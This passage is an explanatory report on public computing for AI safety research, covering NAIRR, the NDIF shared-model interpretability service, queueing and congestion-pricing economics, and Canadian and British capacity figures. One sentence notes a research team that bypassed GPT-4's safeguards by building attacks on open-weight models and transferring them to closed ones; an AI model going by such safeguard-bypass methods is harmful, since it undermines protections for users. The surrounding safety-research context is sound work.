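Donations can also stop. When the NAIRR Pilot began in 2024, Nvidia promised $30 million of support, including $24 million of computing, as FedScoop reported. AWS promised credits for at least 20 projects, according to the NSF. In September 2025, slides from the pilot listed both companies' cloud services, and Google's, as "on pause". The companies may simply have delivered what they promised, but new applicants still couldn't use the services.

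NAIRR's new operations center will not replace these donations, because its award cannot be used to buy infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

### How NDIF shares one model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers access to shared models rather than their own GPUs. It keeps large open-weight models in GPU memory, and researchers send it short programs that read or change a model's activations. Northeastern University developed the service, which runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) explains how it works.

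A student who wants to find which part of a Llama model carries the information that the Louvre is in Paris can use a common method called activation patching. The student runs the model on two unfinished sentences, "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Louvre is in the city of", and replaces an activation in the second with the matching one from the first. If the model then places the Louvre in Rome, the copied activation carried information about the location.

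The student writes the experiment in Python on a laptop, using a free library called NNsight. The laptop downloads an outline of the model, with the shape of each layer but no weights. NNsight records which values to read, what to do with them and where to put the results, then sends these instructions to NDIF.

NDIF queues the request and passes it to the GPUs that hold the model. The GPUs process both sentences layer by layer, replace the activation at the chosen layer, and run the remaining layers. NDIF then returns only the values the student asked to save. The shared model's weights don't change, so the next user gets the original model.

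Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the instructions as a graph. If V and A are the model's own values and operations, and V′ and A′ are the ones the student adds, the graph links them in two ways:

reads ⊆ V × A′

writes ⊆ V′ × A

The combined graph can't contain a loop, so in a single run a student can use layer 5's output to change layer 10 but not the reverse, because the model computes layer 5 first.

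Restricting users to graphs like this also makes it safer for them to share a model. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon lets researchers run any code inside a model, so each researcher needs a separate copy.

Loading a 70-billion-parameter Llama took 44 seconds on an ordinary cluster, while accessing NDIF's loaded copy took 0.7 seconds. Once the model was loaded, the ordinary cluster was slightly faster, running a patching experiment in 2.0 seconds compared with 2.4 through NDIF. The main benefit of NDIF is that researchers don't have to reserve GPUs while they read results and edit code, since saving 43 seconds hardly matters in a two-hour session.

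NDIF has eight H200 GPUs and 24 older A40s, and researchers have published more than 110 papers using NDIF or NNsight, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. The H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the largest Llama 3.1 but not that model and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 together. NDIF lists the smaller Llamas as "hot" and these two models as "warm", which presumably means users may have to wait for the warm models to load.

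NDIF's service is free and was open to users in 2026. Users need an American affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The NSF announced $9 million for the project. HigherGov lists a four-year award that began in May 2024, so it will end in 2028 unless the NSF extends it.

### When sharing saves GPU time

If 50 researchers each reserve eight GPUs for two hours, they use 50 × 8 × 2 = 800 GPU-hours. One shared copy of the model running all day on eight GPUs uses 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours, or 76% less.

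One copy is enough only if the 50 researchers need no more than 24 hours of computing a day in total. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, NDIF handled requests for a model one at a time, so each researcher could use at most about 29 minutes a day if they shared the copy equally. If each used 10 minutes, the copy would be busy for 35% of the day. If each used 30 minutes, as in the earlier example of Project A's sessions, they would need 25 hours.

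Most researchers also work at similar times of day. If all 50 used the model during the same eight hours, each could have less than 10 minutes of computing, and waits would become long well before the copy reached that limit. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 people using an 8-billion-parameter model at once, with very light requests of no more than 24 tokens per prompt. The median response time rose roughly in line with the number of users. The team planned to let several users share one run of the model, which should shorten the queue.

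The saving disappears if the service needs five copies, which would use 960 GPU-hours a day. This could happen if too many people want the model at once, or if they want five different models. A permanent copy also uses more GPU-hours than separate reservations would if people would otherwise have reserved fewer than 12 two-hour sessions a day.

NDIF users can train small additions to a model, such as a probe, a simple model that predicts something from the larger model's activations. But if NDIF handles requests one at a time, a training job that lasts several hours makes everyone else wait. Anyone who wants to retrain the whole model needs a separate copy.

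The European pilot described in *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) ran into several of these limits. It offered a similar service on eight 48-gigabyte GPUs at a university in Ansbach, Germany, and admitted 16 of the 29 researchers who applied. The software couldn't put two models on one GPU, so GPT-2 small took up a whole GPU even though its weights need only about a quarter of a gigabyte. The three main models needed all eight GPUs, but their combined weights would have filled only about 40% of the memory.

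Use peaked at more than 700 requests in a day, and some requests failed under heavy load. Downloading activations sometimes took as long as 30 minutes. Researchers can avoid many of these downloads by doing the analysis on the server and saving only the result.

About half of the users who gave feedback thought the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time, though few responded. They mostly studied GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, which many researchers could run on a single GPU. The pilot is therefore better evidence that a hosted service is convenient than that it opens up research on very large models.

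Heithoff and colleagues also tried running the service on an ordinary academic cluster, but the cluster's time limits on jobs were incompatible with a service that has to stay online. A public pool that hosts models would need to keep some GPUs outside its normal queue.

### Public budgets for closed models

NDIF hosts only open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to closed models without releasing their weights, and encourage them to do so. For now, outside researchers mostly have to use commercial APIs to study closed models.

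NAIRR can cover some of the fees. In 2024, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society, according to FedScoop. The full amount would pay for 100 evaluations like the earlier $10,000 example. Anthropic's initial contribution was access for ten researchers working on climate change. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) still listed API credits for both companies' models in February 2026.

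In a 2022 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, Anderljung and colleagues made the broader proposal that NAIRR's compute budgets should also pay for API access. They wanted one platform for NAIRR's own hosted models and those of outside developers. To persuade developers to take part, NAIRR could pay them, protect their models with strong security, and expect anyone who trained a model on its machines to share it through the platform.

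Safety research on hosted models was expected to be cheap. One study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably cost less than $100 in computing. Giving every AI doctoral student in the United States $500 for computing would have cost about $9.5 million, roughly as much as training one large model at the time. That budget would be too small for today's agent evaluations, because $500 pays for only 50 attempts at AISI's average of $10 each.

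Heim and Anderljung (2022) also proposed a protection against misuse in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. They recommended stricter review for projects that use more compute, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Under such a rule, Project C would face closer checks than Project A, even though both are safety research.

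NAIRR has adopted part of GovAI's plan. According to an NSF brochure, researchers apply for access to some models through the same process as for computing time. But NAIRR awards particular resources instead of a general budget, so a team with 20,000 GPU-hours left over can't simply spend them on a closed model. The API credits also don't provide access to activations.

NDIF comes closest to the interpretability platform that GovAI wanted, but it has its own NSF grant and doesn't offer closed models. The NSF says NAIRR's operations center is supposed to integrate computing, data, models and tools, which could bring NDIF and NAIRR closer together.

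### When developers fund tests of their own models

OpenAI's credits can fund research that makes the company look bad, so a researcher who hopes for more credits next year has a reason to soften a finding or choose a less awkward question. It is hard to know how often this happens because unpublished findings leave no record.

Paying cash removes that incentive, but the test questions still pass through the developer's servers, and the developer can still close the evaluator's account. Under GovAI's scheme, public money would give researchers some financial independence, but developers would still decide whether to offer access and what it included.

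Refusing all help from developers would rule out most outside testing of closed models, so the credits are worth taking if someone other than the developer chooses who receives them and the developer cannot veto publication. Researchers should also disclose the support. At NAIRR, independent reviewers help choose the recipients, although suppliers sit on the matching committee.

Researchers can also do much of their work on hardware the developer doesn't control. The team that bypassed GPT-4's safeguards developed its attacks on open-weight models and then tried them on closed ones. For that kind of study, a free cluster can matter more than a large supply of API credits.

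### A separate pool or part of a larger one

The arrangements below are all free to the user, but they have very different limits on who can use them.

| | Size | Funder or donor | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | 256 A100s | CAIS | New outside users need a Schmidt Sciences safety grant |
| Alignment Project credits | Up to £5 million | AWS | Researchers the project supports |
| OpenAI credits through NAIRR | Up to $1 million pledged | OpenAI | Successful NAIRR applicants |
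| Voltage Park's donation to NAIRR | 1 million H100 hours | Voltage Park | Successful NAIRR applicants in any field |
| NDIF | 8 H200s and 24 A40s | NSF | Researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator |

A separate cluster can be half empty on average and still turn people away. Suppose evaluations like Project B arrive at random, once a week on average, and each needs 64 GPUs for two weeks. A 256-GPU cluster has room for four at a time. If teams that find it full go elsewhere, a standard formula gives the share turned away:

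share turned away = (aᶜ / c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

Here a = 2 is the average number of evaluations that would be running if space were unlimited, and c = 4 is the number of places. About 10% of teams would find the cluster full, even though 55% of its GPUs would be idle on average. A reserved share of the same size in a general pool would waste less, because preemptible jobs from other fields could use the idle GPUs.

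Staff at a specialist pool are more likely to have seen a user's software problems before, and applicants don't have to convince reviewers from other fields. CAIS also gives users an account instead of making them apply for a fixed number of hours, so an evaluator who already has access can start work when a new model appears.

But a pool built for safety research can be harder to get into than a general one. An independent researcher in Britain can apply to Gateway directly, but would need a principal investigator and a Schmidt Sciences grant to join the CAIS cluster. This gives Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, a lot of influence over who can use the cluster. If it favoured one area of safety research, researchers in other areas would lose access to the compute as well as the grants.

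A pool that relies on one donor can also close quickly if the donor loses interest. National pools depend on governments, which change their priorities too, but AIRR kept running when the UK government moved it to a different department. A reserved share of a national machine therefore looks better for evaluators than a separate cluster of the same size, if specialists decide who gets access. Interpretability researchers may benefit more from a hosted model, since they often need access to a model's activations more than they need whole GPUs.

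### How the three projects fare

**Project A** is a very good fit for NDIF. The student could study a 70-billion-parameter Llama without reserving eight GPUs, and pauses between experiments would not use up an allocation. The student could even use the largest Llama 3.1. A British student would first need an American collaborator. Training sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens would be a poor use of the shared model, so the student should use published ones or train new ones on a separate GPU.

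**Project B** would do best on the CAIS cluster if the nonprofit already had access. The 64 GPUs the project needs would be a quarter of the cluster. If an A100 did half as much work per hour as the chips the team had planned for, the project would need 128 GPUs, or half the cluster, to finish on time. If the nonprofit didn't already have an account, the two-week deadline would leave little time to get one.

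A hosted model could also work if the service added the new release quickly. The National Research Platform, an American academic computing network, hosts open-weight models but asks each user to stay within a limit of 2 to 16 simultaneous requests, depending on the model. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model has the highest limit, according to UW-Madison Data Science. With 16 agents running at once, Project B could finish 1,000 attempts in two weeks only if the attempts averaged less than about 5 hours and 20 minutes. With two agents, the attempts would have to average less than about 40 minutes. Users can ask for higher limits before a deadline, but the platform advises most heavy users to run their own copy of the model.

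**Project C** would occupy the whole CAIS cluster for about 33 days, or 65 if the cluster's A100s ran at half the expected speed. It would use a fifth of Voltage Park's donation to NAIRR. The Alignment Project's credits could cover its £400,000 cost, but that would take 8% of the maximum pledge. Hosting services can't help with the training, because the project has to create its models first, but they could make the results more useful. According to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF can load models on request, including checkpoints saved during training. If Project C's team published its checkpoints, a student like Project A's could study how the models changed without training them again.

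## Whether capacity is underbuilt when no one can profit from it

The rules in earlier sections divide a fixed number of GPUs, but someone also has to decide how many to buy. A cloud company with more customers than GPUs can raise its prices, and the extra profit gives it a reason to expand. A free pool earns nothing from a long queue, and a pool under the American break-even rule can't save a surplus. Both kinds of pool grow only when a government, university or donor chooses to pay for more GPUs.

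### Three different shortages

Safety researchers who say they lack compute may mean that public pools are too small for everyone, that safety projects get too little of what exists, or that safety groups don't have the money to rent GPUs anywhere.

| Shortage | What would be good evidence of it | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The pools are too small | Good projects in many fields get no time, although the machines are busy with useful work | More capacity, owned or rented |
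| Safety gets too little of the pools | Safety proposals fail more often than equally good proposals in other fields | Reserved shares or specialist reviewers |
| Safety groups have too little money | Groups with sound projects can't pay market prices | Grants or cloud credits |

Project B's nonprofit could rent the 64 GPUs it needs for about $63,400 at the late-November market price, if a provider had them in stock. Even if it couldn't afford this, doubling the size of Isambard-AI wouldn't help, because AIRR has no open route for a nonprofit that needs 21,504 GPU-hours.

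Ten copies of each of the three example projects would need about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, which would cost roughly $6.6 million to rent at the same price. That is far less than the £750 million for AIRR's next machine, so a funder could support a field of that size by renting compute instead of building a machine. The field's actual needs are unknown because safety groups don't publish a combined figure for their compute spending and the pools don't publish safety's share of their awards. Two of the ten projects in the University of Bristol's showcase of Isambard-AI's first year were about AI security, but the university picked the projects to show the machine's range, so they don't indicate safety's share of its use.

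Most of the theory and nearly all of the data concern the total size of the pools.

### Benefits that spill over

Economists call a benefit that reaches people who didn't pay for it a "spillover." If Project B's team finds that a new model is good at breaking into computer networks and publishes the result, the developer can fix the model, other developers can check theirs, and network owners can prepare, but the nonprofit can't charge any of them for the benefit.

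Suppose a safety cluster costs $2 million a year and is worth $300,000 a year to each of 20 universities. The total benefit is $6 million, three times the cost, but no university would build the cluster alone. If all 20 split the bill, each would pay $100,000 and gain $200,000 after costs. But any one of them would gain more by refusing to pay and using the published results, as long as the others still funded the cluster.

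Canada's national clusters have had this problem. The federal government expects provinces and universities to match part of its spending on the clusters. The *Evaluation of the Digital Research Infrastructure (DRI) Strategy* (2024), by the federal department for science and industry (ISED), found that only 35 of 133 member universities and colleges helped to pay for advanced computing. The universities that host the machines paid much more than the rest. Some partners resisted funding national services because they thought they were paying for other institutions and provinces.

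The federal government had already raised its share of the cost of national activities from 40% to 60%, but the Digital Research Alliance of Canada still had to negotiate the rest with each partner separately. For 2022–23, the Alliance planned C$33 million of capital and operating spending and C$18.5 million of regional support, but it provided C$10 million in total, of which C$0.6 million went to infrastructure. By then, close to 80% of the national computing equipment needed immediate renewal.

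Free-riding probably contributed to that delay, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from other causes. ISED relied heavily on interviews, and the interviewees also blamed the pandemic, hardware prices and the Alliance's own reorganisation.

Countries face the same temptation as universities. Less than 1% of the world's population lives in the UK, so most of the people who would benefit from a British discovery about controlling AI live elsewhere. A government that counted only its residents' gains would spend too little. Some benefits stay in the country, such as trained staff and early knowledge of the results. AI companies also keep part of the benefit of their safety research, because a developer that understands its model can sell a more reliable product.

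Spillovers are a good reason to subsidise safety research, but not necessarily a reason for the public to own the GPUs, because a grant for cloud time would support the same experiments.

### Hotelling and Coase on who should pay

In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation and of Railway and Utility Rates*, Hotelling (1938) argued that users should pay only marginal cost, the cost of serving one more person, and that taxes should cover the remaining costs. A toll on an uncrowded bridge, for example, keeps some people from crossing even though their crossing would cost almost nothing.

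The example cluster from the cost recovery discussion resembles that bridge. Running an idle GPU costs about 15 cents an hour, but the pool charges $3.26. If the pool charged 15 cents, Project A's bill would fall from $10,400 to $480, but taxpayers would have to cover about $1.9 million of the cluster's $2.0 million annual cost.

In *The Marginal Cost Controversy*, Coase (1946) agreed with Hotelling that an extra unit should cost the user no more than it costs to supply, but argued that users should also cover the total cost. If they never have to, the government can only guess whether the service is worth providing. Hotelling's scheme also takes money from taxpayers who don't use the service, and the taxes themselves do economic damage.

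Coase proposed a two-part charge instead, with a fixed fee for access plus the marginal cost of each use. If 40 labs shared the example cluster, each could pay about $47,700 a year plus 15 cents per GPU-hour. A student in one of those labs could then run Project A for $480, but a student whose lab couldn't afford the fee would have no access, even when GPUs were idle.

Coase's test works less well for safety research than for most services, because the fee a lab pays reflects what computing is worth to that lab, and much of the value of a published safety result goes to other people. But Hotelling's approach still requires someone to estimate that value before spending $1.9 million a year, and the available estimates are poor.

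Their disagreement is about a machine with spare capacity. On a busy machine, each extra job also delays other users, so its marginal cost includes the congestion charge described earlier.

### When congestion charges would pay for the machine

Those charges raise exactly enough to pay for the right amount of capacity under two conditions, as Mohring and Harwitz (1962) proved for roads in *Highway Benefits*. Each extra unit of capacity must cost the same as the last, and delay must depend only on the ratio of traffic to capacity, so that twice as many cars on a road twice as wide move at the same speed as before. Economists call these conditions constant returns to scale.

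For a computing centre, let λ be the number of jobs that arrive each hour, μ the number the machine can handle, c the hourly cost of a unit of capacity, and v the cost of delaying one job by an hour. Delay per job is some function f of the load r = λ/μ. The centre wants to minimise the cost of capacity and delay together:

cμ + vλ f(r)

At the best capacity, the last unit costs as much as the delay it saves, so c = v r² f′(r), where f′ is the rate at which delay grows with load. The congestion charge is v r f′(r) per job. Multiplying it by the number of jobs, λ = rμ, gives

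revenue = v r² f′(r) × μ = cμ

which is the full cost of the capacity.

Suppose 100 jobs arrive each hour, a unit of capacity costs $1 an hour, an hour's delay costs $4, and each job is delayed by λ/μ hours, where λ is the number of jobs arriving per hour and μ is the capacity. The best capacity is 200 units and the ideal charge is $2 per job, so the centre collects $200 an hour, which equals what it spends on capacity. If it had built less, the ideal charges would bring in more than it spent, which would be a sign to expand.

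### Why a queue needs a subsidy

The second condition fails in a queue with random arrivals. Doubling both the jobs and the capacity shortens the delay, because large machines absorb bursts better than small ones. In the single-server queue used earlier, the average time from submission to completion is 1 / (μ − λ), which halves when μ and λ both double.

The centre now wants to minimise

cμ + vλ / (μ − λ)

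One more unit of capacity costs c and saves vλ / (μ − λ)² in delay. These are equal when

μ = λ + √(vλ/c)

The congestion charge, v × λ × dW/dλ, is also vλ / (μ − λ)², so it equals c at the best capacity. The centre collects c for each of λ jobs but pays c for each of μ units of capacity, so its revenue covers only λ/μ of its costs.

The table uses the same prices as before and assumes that 100 jobs an hour arrive whatever the charge.

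| Capacity | Hourly cost of capacity | Hourly cost of delay | Total | Congestion charge per job | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | $105 | $80 | $185 | $16.00 | $1,600 |
| 110 | $110 | $40 | $150 | $4.00 | $400 |
| **120** | **$120** | **$20** | **$140** | **$1.00** | **$100** |
| 130 | $130 | $13 | $143 | $0.44 | $44 |

The best capacity is 120. Charges bring in $100 an hour, so someone has to provide the other $20. That $20 pays for the spare capacity, which sits idle a sixth of the time and keeps everyone's wait short.

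Mendelson's 1985 paper on computing centres, which also let the centre choose its capacity, likewise concluded that a centre run for the greatest net benefit of its organisation makes a loss. The centre in his model belonged to a single organisation, which could cover the loss from its own budget. A national pool has many users and funders, and each can hope that another will pay.

The table also shows why a profit-seeking owner without competitors might underbuild. At a capacity of 110, the congestion charges bring in $400 an hour from a machine that costs $110. Expanding to 120 would help users but wipe out the profit. In practice, a high charge would drive some jobs away, so the owner would gain less from keeping the machine small than the table suggests.

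Larger pools need a smaller subsidy relative to their cost. With 10,000 jobs an hour, the best capacity is 10,200 and charges cover 98% of the cost. With one job an hour, the best capacity is 3 and charges cover a third. Urgent work also needs more spare capacity. If an hour's delay costs $36 instead of $4, the best capacity for 100 jobs an hour rises from 120 to 160, and charges cover 62.5% of the cost. A small cluster for urgent safety evaluations would therefore need a particularly large subsidy relative to its cost.

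However, a rule that a pool must break even wouldn't by itself cause much underbuilding. If the pool in the table had to cover its costs from congestion charges alone, it could build about 118.4 units instead of 120, and the combined cost of capacity and delay would rise by about 14 cents an hour, or a tenth of a percent. The spillovers matter much more, because a pool that recovers its costs turns away projects that are valuable to the public but can't pay. Free pools avoid that problem, but they have no revenue to help them decide when to expand, so they have to rely on how much compute people request.

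### Requests and capacity in Canada

Canada publishes the best figures. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada awarded 31% of requested GPU time in 2025, up from 21% the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU capacity (RGU-years) | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| GPU time requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| GPU time awarded | 5,022 (21%) | 13,673 (31%) |
| Processor capacity (core-years) | 232,560 | 700,192 |
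| Processor time requested | 444,810 | 491,353 |
| Processor time awarded | 189,102 (43%) | 416,260 (84%) |

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's GPU capacity for 2024 is uncertain. The summary of its *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results* gives 4,237 RGU-years, but the cluster-by-cluster table adds up to 6,164, a figure the Alliance repeated a year later. The higher figure is more plausible because the Alliance awarded 5,022 RGU-years in 2024, which is more than the lower figure. If the higher figure is right, capacity roughly tripled in 2025 rather than growing to 4.6 times its 2024 level.

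Even in 2025, all of Canada's allocatable GPUs together came to only 44% of what applicants requested.

Ordinary processors had been scarce too. From 2016 to 2024, the Alliance and its predecessor awarded between 40% and 58% of the processor time requested. New machines then tripled capacity while requests rose by only 10%, and capacity exceeded the total requested. This is good evidence that adding capacity can end a shortage, and it suggests that researchers don't automatically ask for more whenever a free resource grows.

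GPU requests, by contrast, rose 83% between 2024 and 2025. From 2016 to 2024, both capacity and requests grew about 6.5 times, and applicants received around 20% of what they requested in most years. AI research was expanding quickly, so real demand may have kept pace with capacity. But the share could also have stayed steady if applicants had learned to request about five times what they expected to receive.

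The existing GPUs would have been enough in 2025 only if applicants had overstated their needs by an average factor of 2.25. Some applicants probably did overstate their needs, because proportional cuts strongly reward large requests, but an average that high seems unlikely when technical staff check each request. Canada most likely had a real shortage of GPUs, though a smaller one than the requests suggest.

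Closing the gap between capacity and requests would have been fairly cheap. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada values an RGU-year at C$1,167, including equipment and running costs. At that rate, the missing 24,387 RGU-years would have cost about C$28 million a year. The actual cost might be higher, because new GPUs might cost more than this average and better odds of getting an allocation might attract more applicants.

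The Digital Research Alliance of Canada has begun to expand its AI compute. *The Alliance invites proposals to expand artificial intelligence compute resources* offered up to C$40 million in 2025–26 for dedicated AI clusters and described the need as urgent.

The 2026 competition offered GPUs on the same five clusters as the year before, so the share awarded could have risen much only if the host sites added GPUs or applicants asked for less. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Annual Reports* page links to the 2026 results. One award went to a Dalhousie University group that studies the welfare of dairy cows and poultry. According to A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026), the group received 10 RGU-years of GPU time, or about 7,300 hours on an H100. This is more than twice what Project A needs.

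### Mixed signs in Britain

The official evaluation of AIRR, published in November 2026, found that capacity was enough to meet users' demand during the period it covered. Salmon reports that the evaluation also found early signs of strain as Sovereign AI gave start-ups more computing time. However, the University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI, says that every call for access has been oversubscribed, and that the machine served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year.

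Both accounts can be true. The evaluation covers AIRR's set-up and early operation, while the university describes a longer period. A call can also be oversubscribed while GPUs sit idle, because each call has its own budget of GPU-hours. If UKRI offers 2 million GPU-hours and applicants ask for 4 million, half of the requested time is refused, even though 2 million GPU-hours is about 4% of what the machine can supply in a year. In that case, the remedy is a larger or faster call rather than more GPUs.

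The phrase "sufficient for users" also leaves out people who never became users. Project B's nonprofit doesn't appear in records of how long AIRR's users waited, because it isn't eligible for any of the open routes. If UKRI published the hours requested, awarded and used for every call, outsiders could tell whether the problem was the size of the machine, the size of the calls or the rules on who can apply.

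### What NAIRR asked for and what it got

The NAIRR Task Force, the official body that designed the American resource, asked for $2.6 billion over six years in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). Of that, about $2.25 billion would go to computing and other resources, and $55 million to $65 million a year would go to the organisation running NAIRR.

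The new operations center's award averages $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the lower figure. Other federal budgets and corporate donations pay for the program's computing, so NAIRR's full value is larger than any award in its name.

Voltage Park donated one million GPU-hours in total, far fewer than the planned NAIRR budget could buy. The plan was for $2.25 billion over six years, or $375 million a year if spread evenly. Spent entirely on H100s at $2.95 an hour, that would buy about 127 million GPU-hours a year, nearly three times the capacity of Isambard-AI.

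NAIRR is much smaller than its designers wanted, but this is weaker evidence of a shortage than Canada's figures. The task force proposed the $2.6 billion to Congress for a new national service, and it had no queue of applicants to measure.

### Forecasts of demand

Technopolis, a consultancy, estimated for the UK government that the country's demand for AI compute will rise from 33–40 billion H100 GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, about a 28- to 33-fold increase in around five years. In an earlier press release, the government forecast a 5.7-fold rise in demand for the most advanced computing by 2035. The two forecasts may define demand differently, but policymakers would make very different plans depending on which one they relied on.

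Some of the Technopolis figures are hard to reconcile. Salmon reports Technopolis's estimate that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand for advanced computing. Fifteen percent of 33 billion GPU-hours is about 5 billion, roughly 100 times what Isambard-AI, by far the largest AI machine in those programmes, can supply in a year. Perhaps the 15% is a share of users rather than of GPU-hours.

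The forecast for 2031 is equivalent to about 126 million H100s running continuously. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 88 gigawatts, more than twice Britain's average electricity demand. Newer chips do far more work per watt, and much of the computing could happen abroad. Still, people are unlikely to buy that much computing unless it becomes much cheaper, so the forecast is little help in deciding how many GPUs the government should buy.

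The survey behind the study overrepresents users of national facilities and may also exaggerate demand. techUK's *Call for input* was open to anyone who used, or expected to use, high-performance computing for AI in the UK, and people who want more of it have more reason to reply.

A demand forecast also has to assume a price. Project A's student might honestly request eight GPUs for a study if compute were free, but only one for the same study at $3.26 per GPU-hour.

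### Published returns on public computing

Evaluations of public supercomputers usually find that they pay for themselves several times over.

| Investment | Reported benefit per £1 spent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer | £8.30 | London Economics |
| National and regional machines of the EPSRC, a British research council | £6.50 to £19.50 | Zachariadis and colleagues |
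| Met Office supercomputing | £9 | Zachariadis and colleagues |
| UK public investment in AI compute | £6 | Salmon |

London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown of benefits, counting £4.2 billion against costs of £100 million for the machine and £400 million in research funding. About £3.7 billion came from academic research, through discoveries that were sold, knowledge passed to firms and the private research that followed. Spin-out companies, new products and trained staff moving into industry provided around £517 million.

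Without the estimated £3.7 billion value of academic research, the benefits would barely cover the £500 million cost. ARCHER2's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the £400 million. If the machine had never existed, funders could have spent that money on other research, which would have had its own benefits.

The funder, UKRI, commissioned the ARCHER2 study, and the EPSRC commissioned the same consultancy to evaluate its machines. A funder has an interest in a high figure, though that doesn't make the estimates wrong. Zachariadis and colleagues also warn against comparing the ratios, because the evaluators used different methods. The Met Office figure, for example, comes from comparing its programme with doing nothing, not from simply dividing benefits by spending.

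The return of £8.30 per pound is an average for the whole programme, but a government deciding whether to expand needs to know what the next pound would achieve. A new machine would return less than the average if the best projects already have most of the computing time they need, because it would then support weaker ones. If reviewers have been turning away excellent projects, it could return more.

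These methods work poorly for safety research. A language model trained on Isambard-AI may lead to a company whose sales an economist can count. If a developer delays a dangerous model because of Project B's evaluation, the benefit is avoiding an accident. To value that benefit, an economist would have to estimate how likely the accident was and how much harm it would have done, and both estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

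### The case that the pools are big enough

Pools could serve more people without buying more hardware. Users of the Boston University pool described earlier left 22,836 of their reserved GPU-hours unused in three months, slightly more than Project B's total. Zachariadis and colleagues found that British operators record how much of a machine users reserve but not how much useful work it does. Funders can't tell from these records whether a full machine is productive. One director told the researchers that scientific output was "poorly correlated" with the hours a project used.

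This argument applies only to GPUs that people reserve and don't use. Idle GPUs that nobody has reserved are useful because the next job can start on them at once. The best capacity in the queueing example left a sixth of the machine free for that reason. A funder who treated all idle time as waste would make the queue longer.

Building far ahead of demand is also expensive. ISED puts the useful life of a high-performance computer at three to five years. If the example cluster lasted three years instead of five, its annual cost would rise from $2.0 million to about $2.67 million, and its break-even rate from $3.26 to $4.35. A pool that bought GPUs in 2026 for the demand it expected in 2030 could have worn-out machines by the time the users arrived. However, H100s date from 2022 and still rent for about $3 an hour, so recent GPUs have kept more of their value than a three-to-five-year life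 suggests.

Private clouds already supply computing to anyone who can pay, and governments are buying it. The UK's plans for AIRR include cloud services and possible partnerships with private companies to run new machines, according to techUK. *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds* (Potter, 2026) reports that Canada's federal government added C$700 million to its AI Compute Access Fund, which helps firms pay for computing, bringing the total to C$1 billion. The first call under the new money is for health and life sciences.

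Cloud credits work well when researchers are short of money, since a credit can be worth as much to them as a place on a public machine. They work less well when clouds are short of GPUs, and only 30% of H100 listings in the price index described earlier had confirmed stock. If the number of GPUs on the market is fixed for the next few months, new credits mostly raise the price everyone pays. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warns that some public compute schemes may just subsidise established companies.

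The Canadian top-up would cover the C$28 million annual gap in GPU requests for about 25 years, which also weakens the idea that governments can't afford more academic computing. The Canadian government had money for compute and gave it to firms, perhaps because a company's growth is easier to show than the benefit of a published result that anyone can use.

Finally, people build computers for reasons other than profit. *Inside the GTA facility housing one of Canada's most powerful supercomputers* (Scott, 2026) describes Trillium, which the Canadian and Ontario governments fund and the University of Toronto owns. The site holds close to C$200 million of hardware, and researchers from British Columbia to Newfoundland use it to simulate oceans and stars. Governments also want computing that foreign companies don't control. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign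 AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) describes a plan for about 17 to 25 times the power of AIRR's next machine, partly to keep small start-ups from being crowded out.

Governments seeking economic growth or national security can build a great deal of capacity, as AIRR's planned twentyfold expansion shows. Their motives also influence who gets to use it. A government that builds for economic growth has a reason to favour start-ups, and one that builds for national security will reserve time for its own agencies. An independent evaluator could therefore wait just as long for time on a much larger machine.

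Even a willing funder may have to wait for electricity. *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (Euronews, 2026) reports that a lack of power could delay the country's largest AI machine for years. In November 2026, a House of Lords committee began an inquiry into Britain's computing capacity, and *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (Business Quarter, 2026) lists electricity costs and grid connections among the committee's concerns. While new sites wait for a connection, renting existing GPUs and recovering idle ones are the quickest ways to give researchers more computing time.
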